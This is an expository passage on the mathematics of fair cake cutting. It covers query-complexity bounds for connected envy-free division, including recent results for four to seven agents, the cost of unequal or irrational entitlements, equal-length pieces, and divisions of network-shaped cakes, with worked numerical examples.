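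A long list of marks can still make the envy very small. Suppose each agent's marks divide the cake into intervals worth δ to her. The referee can pick any valuations that fit the marks and choose a connected envy-free division for those valuations. Each agent's true value for a piece differs from the assumed value by at most 2δ, so nobody's envy exceeds 4δ. With 399 marks per agent, it is at most one percent of the cake (own derivation).

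## Connected pieces and approximately envy-free division

Envy-free protocols may give an agent many separate slices. This hardly matters with cake, but Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, point out that scattered bits of land or time may be of little use. Someone who needs a laboratory for an eight-hour experiment can't run it in 48 separate ten-minute slots. An additive valuation just adds up the values of the slots, whether or not they are adjacent, so the model has to require connected pieces as a separate condition. This limits the referee to n − 1 cuts.

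The Even–Paz protocol gives each agent a connected piece and is exactly proportional. Exact envy-freeness is possible with a bounded number of queries if the pieces may be disconnected. But for three or more agents, no finite protocol always finds an envy-free division into connected pieces, even though one always exists. In that case, a finite protocol can at best guarantee that no agent's envy exceeds some tolerance ε.

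### Existence without a protocol

Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall proved in 1980 that a connected envy-free division exists for any number of agents. Francis Su's 1999 proof is easiest to picture for three agents. The lengths of three connected pieces add up to 1, so every way of making two cuts corresponds to a point in a triangle. Su divides this triangle into many small ones and assigns their corners to Ann, Bo and Cy so that every small triangle has one corner for each of them. He then asks the agent at each corner which piece she would choose from the division that corner represents.

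Nobody chooses an empty piece, which restricts the answers along the edges of the large triangle. Sperner's lemma then guarantees a small triangle whose three corners have three different answers. These corners represent almost the same division, in which Ann, Bo and Cy each want a different piece. Smaller triangles give better approximations, but the exact division appears only as the limit of an infinite sequence.

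Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that every other method must also fail to be finite. His proof uses valuations like these, where each agent's value is spread evenly within each third of the cake (own example):

| | Left third | Middle third | Right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Agent B | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
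| Agent C | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

If A takes the left third, B the middle and C the right, nobody envies anyone. No other pair of cuts gives an envy-free division. If the middle piece gets larger at both ends, A and B will both accept only that piece, and if it gets smaller at both ends, nobody wants it. If both cuts move to the right, only B might still accept the right-hand piece, and only if the first cut has moved at least twice as far as the second. But then A and C both want the left-hand piece. A similar argument applies if both cuts move to the left.

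In general, the larger value can be any number t between 1/3 and 1/2, and the referee knows neither t nor where the required cuts are. Stromquist compares this to guessing an arbitrary real number while learning only whether each guess is too high or too low. Even if a mark lands on a required cut, slightly different valuations would give the same answers but require cuts elsewhere. Stromquist repeatedly adjusts the valuations in this way to construct ones for which the protocol never marks the required cuts.

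Proportionality avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on ties. In the example, everyone gets 0.36, which is more than 1/3. With the second cut at 2/3, the first can be anywhere between 0.309 and 0.358 without taking anyone below 1/3 (own calculation). If all agents have the same valuation, the cuts have no room to move, but the referee can ask for the marks at 1/3 and 2/3 because he knows those values in advance. He can't ask for the mark at t, which he doesn't know.

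Brânzei and Nisan turned the impossibility into a lower bound on the number of queries needed for approximate division. They consider three agents and keep marks out of two short intervals where the required cuts must lie. While these intervals are worth k to every agent, any connected division with cuts at existing marks leaves someone with envy of at least k/100. They can answer each new cut query so that k falls by a factor of at most 100. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε), and the same holds for more than three agents.

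### Marking the cake into small cells

In the basic approximation method, also from Brânzei and Nisan, each agent simply marks the cake into cells each worth a small amount δ to her, and the referee assembles a division from the marks.

A good division must be available, because we can take an exact connected envy-free division and move each of its cuts to the nearest mark made by any agent. The exact division exists, although the referee doesn't know where it is. A cut moved this way passes no other mark, so it stays within a single cell of each agent and changes the value of a neighbouring piece by at most δ. Nobody's envy then exceeds 4δ, the same limit as for the one-round method in the previous section.

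The referee can search for such a division without further queries, because he can use the marks to estimate any piece's value to any agent, up to a small error. Alternatively, he can use the one-round method, which takes about 4/ε marks per agent. Stromquist's theorem does not rule out this method, because the referee chooses the valuations for which he finds an exact division and therefore knows them completely.

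The total is O(n/ε) queries, so each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about ten times as many marks. Seven agents need 2,793 marks at ε = 0.01 and 279,993 at ε = 0.0001 (own calculation). Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that this growth was unavoidable for four or more agents.

### Binary search for up to five agents

A protocol that halves the remaining uncertainty every few queries needs only about log(1/ε) queries, or a small power of that. Xiaotie Deng, Qi Qi and Amin Saberi published the first such algorithm for three agents in 2012. Hollender and Rubinstein's *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) gave one for four agents, which disproved the conjecture.

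Their algorithm starts with four pieces that the first agent values equally. If this division isn't already envy-free, the cuts move so that the value of her favourite pieces rises. Throughout the movement, either she is indifferent between her three favourite pieces and at least two of the other agents want the fourth, or she is indifferent between her two favourites and each of the remaining pieces has at least two other agents who want it. The movement must stop before her favourite piece is worth the whole cake, and the division is envy-free where it stops. The referee can find this point without following the movement, by binary search on the value of her favourite pieces.

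This approach didn't extend to five agents. In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki solved that case and also proved that seven agents need far more queries. For additive valuations and a fixed number of agents, the bounds are now as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Agents | Queries needed | Queries sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (exact) | 2 (exact) |
| 3 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
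| 5 | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |
| 6 | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| 7 or more | ε^(−1/3) | 1/ε |

When ε falls from 10^−6 to 10^−12, log(1/ε) doubles and its square quadruples, while ε^(−1/3) grows a hundredfold and 1/ε a millionfold (own calculation). Nobody knows which kind of growth is necessary for six agents.

Mackenzie and Suzuki had AI systems develop the proofs, and their computer-checked proofs in Lean cover the main query theorems.

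Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*, independently found another algorithm for five agents. Its central idea is easiest to see with three agents. The referee makes one cut, the anchor, and divides the cake to its left into two pieces so that, whichever agent leaves, the other two can share these pieces without envying each other. To do this, each agent marks the point that they think halves the cake to the left of the anchor, and the referee cuts at the median mark. This works because at least two agents then like the left piece at least as much as the middle one, and at least two like the middle piece at least as much as the left one.

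The anchor now moves from the left end of the cake to the right end. At first everyone prefers the piece to the right of the anchor, and at the end nobody does. The procedure stops when the last agent who prefers it becomes indifferent between it and another piece. She takes the right-hand piece, and the other two share the rest.

On the example cake, the last such agent is Cy. The anchor stops at 13/18, and Bo has the median mark, at 5/18. The agents value the three pieces like this (own calculation):

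| | [0, 0.278] | [0.278, 0.722] | [0.722, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Bo | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Cy | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

Cy takes the right piece, Ann the left and Bo the middle. Nobody envies anyone, and everyone has a connected piece, whereas the first envy-free division of this cake gave Ann two slices. A referee who can only ask questions would approximate these cuts by binary search.

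With five agents, the referee prepares four pieces. One starts at the left end of the cake, one at the right end, and the other two start at the anchor and extend in opposite directions. The referee chooses their lengths so that any four agents could share them without envying each other. The pieces grow together until they close the gap on one side of the anchor. If the anchor is at the left end, the gap to its right is the whole cake and everyone prefers it. If the anchor is at the right end, that gap is empty and nobody wants it. Somewhere in between, the last agent to prefer the right gap becomes indifferent. Since she still wants it, it can't be empty, so the left gap must have closed. She takes the right gap, and the others share the four prepared pieces.

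This algorithm uses O(log³(1/ε)) evaluation queries. Valuations don't have to be additive, but they must be monotone, meaning that enlarging a piece never lowers its value. The referee also needs to know a limit on how fast a piece's value can change when its endpoints move. Without this limit, all the value could lie in an interval too short to find with evaluation queries.

### The planar search

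Mackenzie and Suzuki's algorithm for five agents searches a square instead of a line. The referee makes four cuts to divide the cake into five connected pieces, placing them so that one agent has the second piece as a favourite, another has the third, and each of the other three has a favourite among the first, fourth and fifth. These conditions fix two of the cut positions once the other two are known, so each such division corresponds to a point in a square.

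At each point, the referee counts how many of the three remaining agents would take each of the three remaining pieces, and subtracts one from each count. The results add up to zero, so he can draw them as an arrow in a plane. If all three are zero, each piece has exactly one taker, and the division is envy-free.

No agent wants an empty piece. The first piece is empty on the left edge of the square, the fourth on the right edge, and the fifth on the top edge. On the bottom edge, the first and fourth are both empty, so all three agents want the fifth. Because of these restrictions, the arrow makes one full turn as the referee goes once around the square.

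The referee then cuts the square in half. The arrow's turns around the two halves add up to its turn around the whole square, because the two routes follow their shared edge in opposite directions, which cancels that edge's contribution. The arrow's net turn is therefore still nonzero around at least one half. The referee keeps that half and repeats the step until only a tiny cell remains.

The counts are whole numbers and can jump, so the cell may have no corner where exactly one agent chooses each piece. But the referee can combine the assignments from the corners so that each agent gets a different piece, which is her favourite at one corner. Because the divisions at the corners are nearly identical, that piece is nearly her favourite at the others too. The search takes on the order of log(1/ε) halvings, and each halving takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries.

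The method relies on having five agents. With exactly three pieces left to assign, the arrow lies in a plane, where the referee can count its turns from the boundary. Since five agents can't give two votes to each of the three pieces, some piece always has at most one, which lets the referee skip most of the points along an edge.

### A path hidden from seven agents' referee

The lower bound for seven agents starts from a puzzle about a hidden path that visits one point in each of N layers, where each layer has N points. Probing a point reveals the points before and after it on the path, or that it isn't on the path. The first point is known, and the task is to find the last. In the worst case this takes at least N − 1 probes, because there is no reliable way to skip ahead.

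Mackenzie and Suzuki convert the path into two curves in a square. One runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the other from the top left to the bottom right, so they have to meet. Detours keep the curves apart except at one point, whose position gives the end of the path.

The next step is to build seven valuations from the curves. The position of the second cut represents a point on one curve, and the position of the fifth cut represents a point on the other. If these points are too far apart, some agent envies another by more than ε. Every ε-envy-free division with connected pieces therefore shows where the curves meet, and that meeting point gives the end of the path.

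This has to work whichever agent gets which piece. Each agent places extra value on two regions of the cake, and these pairs of regions link all seven agents in a ring. Adding the envy inequalities around the ring then determines the cuts closely enough under any assignment of pieces. Kawase and colleagues had introduced this technique for large groups a month earlier.

The valuations must also keep the path hidden, because an exact answer to a cut query is a real number and could in principle encode the entire path. In this construction, each answer depends on only a few short stretches of the curves and can be computed with a constant number of probes. A protocol that needed few queries would therefore solve the puzzle with few probes.

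The curves take on the order of N³ steps, so the division must be accurate to about 1/N³ to reveal the end of the path. For a given ε, N can therefore be on the order of ε^(−1/3), which gives the lower bound. The bound also applies to the expected number of queries of randomised protocols that succeed with probability at least 2/3. It holds even when value per unit of length stays between two positive constants that don't depend on ε.

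### When the referee knows the valuations

A referee with a full description of every valuation needs no queries but may still need a long computation. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that the O(n/ε) bound doesn't limit that computation.

The problem's difficulty depends partly on how the agents' valuations are described. If the description lists finitely many intervals and each agent's value is spread evenly within each interval, a computer can find an exact connected envy-free division in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. It does this by trying every order of the agents and every choice of intervals for the cuts. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents.

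Kawase and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete when the number of agents can vary. PPAD is a class of problems that must have a solution because a path through an enormous graph has to end somewhere, though following the path may take too long. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, including computing a Nash equilibrium, and researchers know of none. The result holds even when each agent's value per unit of length has only two levels, one twice the other, and changes at most six times along the cake.

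A short program can also describe a valuation that changes too often to list. For valuations described this way, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that ε-envy-free division takes polynomial time for up to five agents and is PPAD-complete for any fixed number of agents that is thirteen or more. For any fixed number that is seven or more, it is at least as hard as every problem in UEOPL, a smaller class in which there is only one path to follow and a computable measure of progress increases along it. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness, but nobody has a fast algorithm for all of UEOPL either.

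The result for seven agents builds on *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* (2026), in which Hollender, Maystre and Risse prove that finding a meeting point of two such curves is UEOPL-hard. They also show that dividing a cake among three agents is hard if valuations needn't be monotone, so that more cake can be worse, even if all three have the same valuation. The efficient algorithms for three, four and five agents therefore depend on monotonicity.

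### What seven agents get for their queries

Suppose seven agents want connected pieces. By the additive bound, an ε-envy-free division guarantees each of them at least 1/7 − 6ε/7. The table compares this share with the number of marks that the cell method uses (own calculation):

| ε | Guaranteed share | Part of 1/7 | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0571 | 40% | 273 |
| 0.01 | 0.1343 | 94% | 2,793 |
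| 0.001 | 0.1420 | 99.4% | 27,993 |
| 0.000001 | 0.142856 | 99.9994% | 27,999,993 |

Even–Paz gives each agent a connected piece worth at least 1/7 after 20 cut queries. A better protocol than the cell method might reduce the numbers in the last column, but they would still grow as ε shrinks, because Mackenzie and Suzuki's lower bound rises tenfold each time a small ε is divided by a thousand. Meanwhile, the guaranteed share only approaches the 1/7 that Even–Paz provides with 20 queries.

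The extra queries therefore serve to limit envy, not to guarantee larger shares. After the 20 marks of Even–Paz, an agent may hold a piece worth exactly 1/7 to her and value someone else's at 4/7, or about 0.571. This happens if she gets the leftmost piece, the part to the right of the first cut is worth 4/7 to her, and one agent receives everything she values there (own derivation). In a 0.01-envy-free division, an agent whose own piece is worth 1/7 to her values every other piece at no more than 0.153.

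## Versions of proportionality that are hard to achieve

The protocols that guarantee every agent 1/n assume equal entitlements, pieces of any length and a cake shaped like a line. With unequal entitlements, a division proportional to them always exists, but the number of queries needed to find it may have no limit. If all pieces must have the same length, a proportional division still exists, but no finite protocol always finds it. If the cake is a branching network and agents want connected pieces, there may be no proportional division.

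### Unequal entitlements

Brandl and Mackenzie call an allocation e-proportional if every agent values her piece at no less than her entitlement, where e is the list of all entitlements.

If the entitlements have a common denominator c, the referee can again treat each agent as several clones with the same tastes. When Ann is entitled to 3/5 of the example cake and Cy to 2/5, the referee finds a proportional division for three clones of Ann and two of Cy. This method needs c clones even if there are only two agents. If the entitlements are 51 and 49 percent, it needs 100 clones, and Even–Paz takes 672 queries if each clone answers separately.

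Robertson and Webb's Cut Near-Halves protocol takes at most 2⌈log₂ c⌉ queries for two agents. Here Ann is owed three fifths of the cake and Cy two fifths. Cy has the smaller claim, so Cy cuts first, at 5/9, in the ratio 2 : 3. Ann then takes a piece that she values at least as much as Cy does. This is the left piece, which is worth 0.827 to her and 2/5 to Cy, and it counts for two of her three fifths. Ann is still owed one fifth and Cy two, so Ann now has the smaller claim and cuts the rest at 0.612, in the ratio 1 : 2. Cy prefers the larger part, so Ann gets the smaller one. After four queries, Ann has 0.884 and Cy has 0.549 (own calculation).

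*The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (Cseh and Fleiner, 2017) extends this idea to n agents. With entitlements measured in units of 1/c, every agent marks the point that divides the cake's value in the ratio ⌊c/2⌋ : ⌈c/2⌉. The referee goes through the marks from left to right, adding up the agents' entitlements, and cuts at the mark where the sum reaches ⌊c/2⌋. Agents with earlier marks share the left part, and those with later marks share the right part. The agent whose mark became the cut may have to split her entitlement between the two parts. She loses nothing, because the cut is at her own mark. The others value their side at least as highly as they would with a cut at their own mark, as in Even–Paz.

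The protocol takes at most 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ c⌉ queries. Each round roughly halves the number of units in a group, so there are at most ⌈log₂ c⌉ rounds. Splitting an agent between two groups adds one to the total size of the groups, but it also comes with one more group, so if we subtract one from each group's size, the sum is still at most n − 1. A group of k agents makes k marks, which is at most 2(k − 1) if k is 2 or more, so each round takes at most 2(n − 1) marks (own derivation). For entitlements of 51 and 49 percent, the bound is 14 queries. Each of these queries asks for a fraction of a part's value and may take a few Robertson–Webb queries.

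Cseh and Fleiner also prove that some problems need Ω(n log c) queries. In their simplest example, n − 1 agents are each entitled to 1/c and one agent to everything else, so the referee must find tiny pieces that these n − 1 agents value. The argument is of little use for entitlements of 51 and 49 percent, where the denominator is large but neither share is small.

### Irrational entitlements

Brandl and Mackenzie prove that a large denominator is enough to make the problem harder. If two agents' entitlements can't be written with a common denominator of c or less, every deterministic protocol needs more than

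⌊log₂ log₂ 2c⌋

queries in the worst case. An irrational entitlement can't be written with any denominator, so no bounded protocol exists.

In one example, a will divides land between a child and a grandchild. The child's share x must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's, so x = (1 − x)/x. The solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. The referee can't guarantee any limit on the number of queries needed to divide the land between these two heirs. Envy-free division among people with equal entitlements does have a limit, even for a million people, because the bound for that problem depends only on the number of people.

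In their proof, Brandl and Mackenzie let the referee replace the cake with several identical copies, where each part of a copy is worth proportionally less. Before asking anything, he knows only the value of a whole copy. With entitlements of 3/5 and 2/5, he needs five copies, three for one agent and two for the other, but no number of copies is enough when the entitlements are irrational.

Queries divide the cake into cells that both agents have valued. The referee can allocate the cells of each copy separately, so a query may reduce the number of copies he needs. But he has only one real cake, so he can't stop until one copy is enough. Brandl and Mackenzie show that if no number of copies up to ℓ is enough, then whatever the referee asks next, some answer leaves him in a position where no number up to ⌊√(ℓ/2)⌋ is enough.

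To see where the square root comes from, suppose a query to the child splits a cell into a left and a right part. The child's values for the parts are now fixed, but the grandchild's value for the cell could be divided between them in any way. If an allocation of copies that would satisfy the child gives the child more parts from one side than the other, the grandchild rejects it when enough of the grandchild's value for the cell is on that side.

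If no answer ruled out both kinds, the grandchild would accept one allocation of each kind under the same answer. The referee could combine copies of these two allocations so that the child received as many left parts as right parts. He could then treat the two parts as one cell again, so the combined allocation would already have worked before the query. If each of the two allocations uses at most m copies, the combination uses at most 2m² copies. This is a contradiction when 2m² ≤ ℓ.

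Suppose no number of copies up to 32,768 is enough at the start. This limit can fall to 128, 8, 2 and 1 over four queries, and the referee then needs a fifth. With irrational entitlements, the starting limit can be as high as we like, so no fixed number of queries is always enough. The result extends to more agents because one agent could have an irrational entitlement while all the others have the same valuation and act as a single agent.

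For rational entitlements, the lower bound grows very slowly. A much higher bound can't hold for all pairs of entitlements, because Lohr showed in 2012 that some pairs with arbitrarily large denominators need at most log₂ log₂ c + 1 queries.

The heirs can still divide the land in finitely many steps. In Cseh and Fleiner's protocol, the grandchild marks off a piece worth exactly 0.382. If the child values it at 0.382 or less, the grandchild takes it and the child gets the rest. Otherwise the child, who values it at 0.382 + d for some positive d, takes it. The grandchild then needs 61.8 percent of the rest, while the child needs slightly less than 38.2 percent. This slack lets the referee round both claims up to rational numbers. If d is 0.1, he can divide the rest in the ratio 2 : 1 in the grandchild's favour. If d is 0.001, the simplest ratio that satisfies both heirs is 34 : 21, and if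 d is a millionth, it is 610 : 377 (own calculation). Since d can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries is enough for every case.

An approximate division is much easier. If the referee sets the shares at 34/55 for the child and 21/55 for the grandchild, Cut Near-Halves takes at most 12 queries, and the grandchild's guarantee is only about 0.00015 below the exact share (own calculation). The impossibility therefore matters only to heirs who insist on the exact shares.

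Shares of 0.618 and 0.382 are easy to achieve if either heir can take the larger one. Both heirs mark the point where the land to the left is worth 0.618 to them. Whoever has the leftmost mark takes the land to its left, and the other values the rest at 0.382 or more. Bei and Suksompong (2019), in *Dividing a Graphical Cake*, use a moving knife in this way to show that one agent can always get α and the other 1 − α if it doesn't matter who gets which share. It never matters when entitlements are equal, so last diminisher and Even–Paz can use the order of the marks to assign agents to parts of the cake. But the will entitles a particular heir to 0.618, and the leftmost mark may belong to the other.

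Unequal entitlements can also make a proportional division into connected pieces impossible. Suppose the cake is the interval from 0 to 1. One agent values it uniformly and is entitled to 3/5 of its value, while the other values only the part from 2/5 to 3/5. Every connected piece that satisfies the first agent contains that whole part, so the second gets nothing of value.

### Pieces of equal length

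Appointment slots and building plots often have a standard size. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, require every agent's piece to have a total length of exactly 1/n and a value of at least 1/n to its owner. They prove that such a division always exists with at most 2n − 2 cuts, and that some cakes need that many. Without the condition on length, n − 1 cuts are enough.

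A cake needs 2n − 2 cuts if, for example, all n agents value only its first 1/n, and value that part uniformly. Each agent must get exactly a 1/n share of the valuable part and the rest of its required length from the worthless part. So both parts must be divided among all n agents, which takes at least n − 1 cuts in each. With unequal entitlements and no length condition, 2n − 2 cuts can also be necessary, and 3n − 4 are always enough.

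Existence is easy to prove for two agents by sliding a window of length 1/2 from the left half of the cake to the right half. If Ann values the left half at more than 1/2, she values the right half at less, so at some position in between, the window is worth exactly 1/2 to her. The other agent then chooses between the window and the rest. On the example cake, Ann's window runs from about 0.253 to 0.753 (own calculation).

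For larger groups, Kawase and colleagues write n as r·s, where r is a prime power. They show that 2r − 2 cuts can divide the cake into r bundles of equal length, and that s agents can share each bundle, all of whom value it at 1/r or more. Repeating this inside each bundle gives a total of

(2r − 2) + r(2s − 2) = 2n − 2

cuts. The argument uses a topological theorem about splitting necklaces, which doesn't show how to find the cuts by asking questions.

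No deterministic finite protocol with Robertson–Webb queries can always find a proportional division into pieces of equal length, even for two agents with the same valuation. In that case, each piece must have a length of exactly 1/2 and a value of exactly 1/2. Suppose that no combination of the current intervals satisfies both conditions. If the referee chooses the next point by its position, he fixes the lengths of the two new intervals but not their values. If he chooses it by value, he fixes the values but not the lengths. Either way, only finitely many answers would create a suitable combination, and the agents' valuation may give a different answer. Some valuation therefore leaves the referee without a solution after every query.

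Under ordinary proportionality, a cut only has to meet a condition on value, and one cut query finds the right place. A fixed length adds a condition on position, and no Robertson–Webb query can directly find a point that meets both. Exact division becomes possible again if the agents can slide two knives continuously, as in the window argument. Kawase and colleagues show that when n is a power of two, n − 1 such movements and 2n − 2 cuts are enough.

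O(n²/ε) ordinary queries are enough to find an ε-proportional division with exactly equal lengths, again with at most 2n − 2 cuts. The method resembles the cell method for connected envy-free division, but the referee searches for cuts that give each agent exactly the right length and a high enough estimated value. For ten agents and ε = 0.01, the method uses 35,990 marks and guarantees each agent 0.09, whereas Even–Paz guarantees 0.10 after 34 marks if the lengths don't have to be equal (own calculation).

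Two agents need far fewer queries than the general method uses (own derivation). Suppose Ann values the left half of the cake at 1/2 or more. The referee keeps a range of starting points for the window, with the window worth at least 1/2 to her at the left end and at most 1/2 at the right end. At each step, the referee asks Ann for the point that halves the value of this range, evaluates the window there, and keeps the half in which the window's value crosses 1/2. As the window moves right, it loses at most the value of the cake its left edge passes over, so after seven steps the window at the left end of the range is worth between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/128 to her. The other agent then chooses. For ε = 0.01, this takes 16 queries, compared with 798 marks under the general method. The number of queries grows only as log(1/ε).

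### Cakes shaped like networks

Bei and Suksompong consider cakes made of roads or cables that meet at junctions. If pieces may be disconnected, the referee can lay all the roads end to end and use any protocol for an interval. The problem is harder when each piece must be connected, even though several pieces may meet at the same junction.

Three equal roads that meet at a junction form a star with three arms. If two agents share it, one of them gets at most 1/3, as in the earlier example. More generally, suppose n agents who value every stretch equally share a star with 2n − 1 equal arms. To get more than one arm's worth, an agent needs parts of at least two arms, joined at the centre. Any leftover outer end of those arms is worth less than a full arm and is cut off from the rest, so no other agent can use it to get more than one arm's worth. Giving every agent more than one arm's worth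 would therefore take at least 2n arms, but the star has only 2n − 1, so at least one agent gets at most 1/(2n − 1).

Bei and Suksompong prove that every connected network allows each agent at least this share. Their method resembles last diminisher. Write α for 1/(2n − 1). After opening any loops, the referee looks for a junction where the branches beyond it are together worth at least α to some agent, while no smaller set of branches further out is. If a single branch with its connecting road is worth enough, he can cut that road so that the piece is worth exactly α to one agent and at most α to the others. Otherwise he adds whole branches until somebody values the bundle at α. The last branch may overshoot, but the bundle is still worth less than 2α to everyone else. The other n − 1 agents value the rest at more than 1 − 2α, and by induction each can get at least

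(1 − 2α)/(2n − 3) = α.

On a line, a knife can stop at any value between 0 and 1 with a connected piece on each side. At a junction, the value of a connected piece may have to jump by a whole branch, which is why the guarantee is lower. A single junction with few arms costs a large group little, as the exact guarantees for stars show:

| Agents | Proportional share | 3 arms | 5 arms | 2n − 1 arms or more |
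|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/11 | 1/12 | 1/19 |

For two agents, the best guarantee on any network is either 1/2 or 1/3. A bridge is a road that isn't part of any loop. If one path contains all the bridges, as in a line or a ring road, a knife can sweep through the whole network while the part behind it and the part ahead both stay connected. The knife stops when the part behind it is worth 1/2 to one of the agents. If no path contains all the bridges, some three bridges behave like the arms of a star, and two agents who spread all their value evenly over those three can't both get more than 1/3.

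Even then, only one of the two agents has to accept less than half. One agent cuts the network into two connected pieces that she values at 1/3 or more each, and the other chooses a piece. If the agents may receive three connected pieces in total, both can get at least 4/9, and with four pieces both can get 13/27, or about 0.48. All these protocols work with Robertson–Webb queries, so the shape of the cake limits the shares, rather than the referee's lack of information.

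Like a proportional share, a share of 1/(2n − 1) leaves room for a great deal of envy, so Yuen and Suksompong bound envy directly. Their algorithms find connected allocations with these tolerances:

| Valuations | Any connected network | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Different | ε = 1/2 | α just below 1/3 |
| Identical | α just below 1/2 | α = 1/2 |

The additive tolerance of 1/2 comes from repeatedly cutting off a connected piece worth at least 1/4 to one remaining agent and less than 1/2 to all of them. The proof follows the one for the 1/3-envy-free algorithm on an interval. On the star with three equal arms, two agents with uniform valuations can't avoid an envy of 1/3, so the smallest tolerance achievable on every network is between 1/3 and 1/2.

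As on an interval, an additive tolerance of 1/2 guarantees nothing to groups of three or more, and this algorithm may leave some agents with no cake. The multiplicative tolerances do guarantee each agent a share of at least α/(α + n − 1). When α is close to 1/3, this bound is nearly 1/(3n − 2), or about 1/28 for ten agents, which is less than the 1/19 that Bei and Suksompong guarantee. When α = 1/2, the bound is 1/(2n − 1) (own calculation). On a star where all agents have the same valuation, limiting envy to a factor of two therefore gives everyone the largest share that can be guaranteed on every network.
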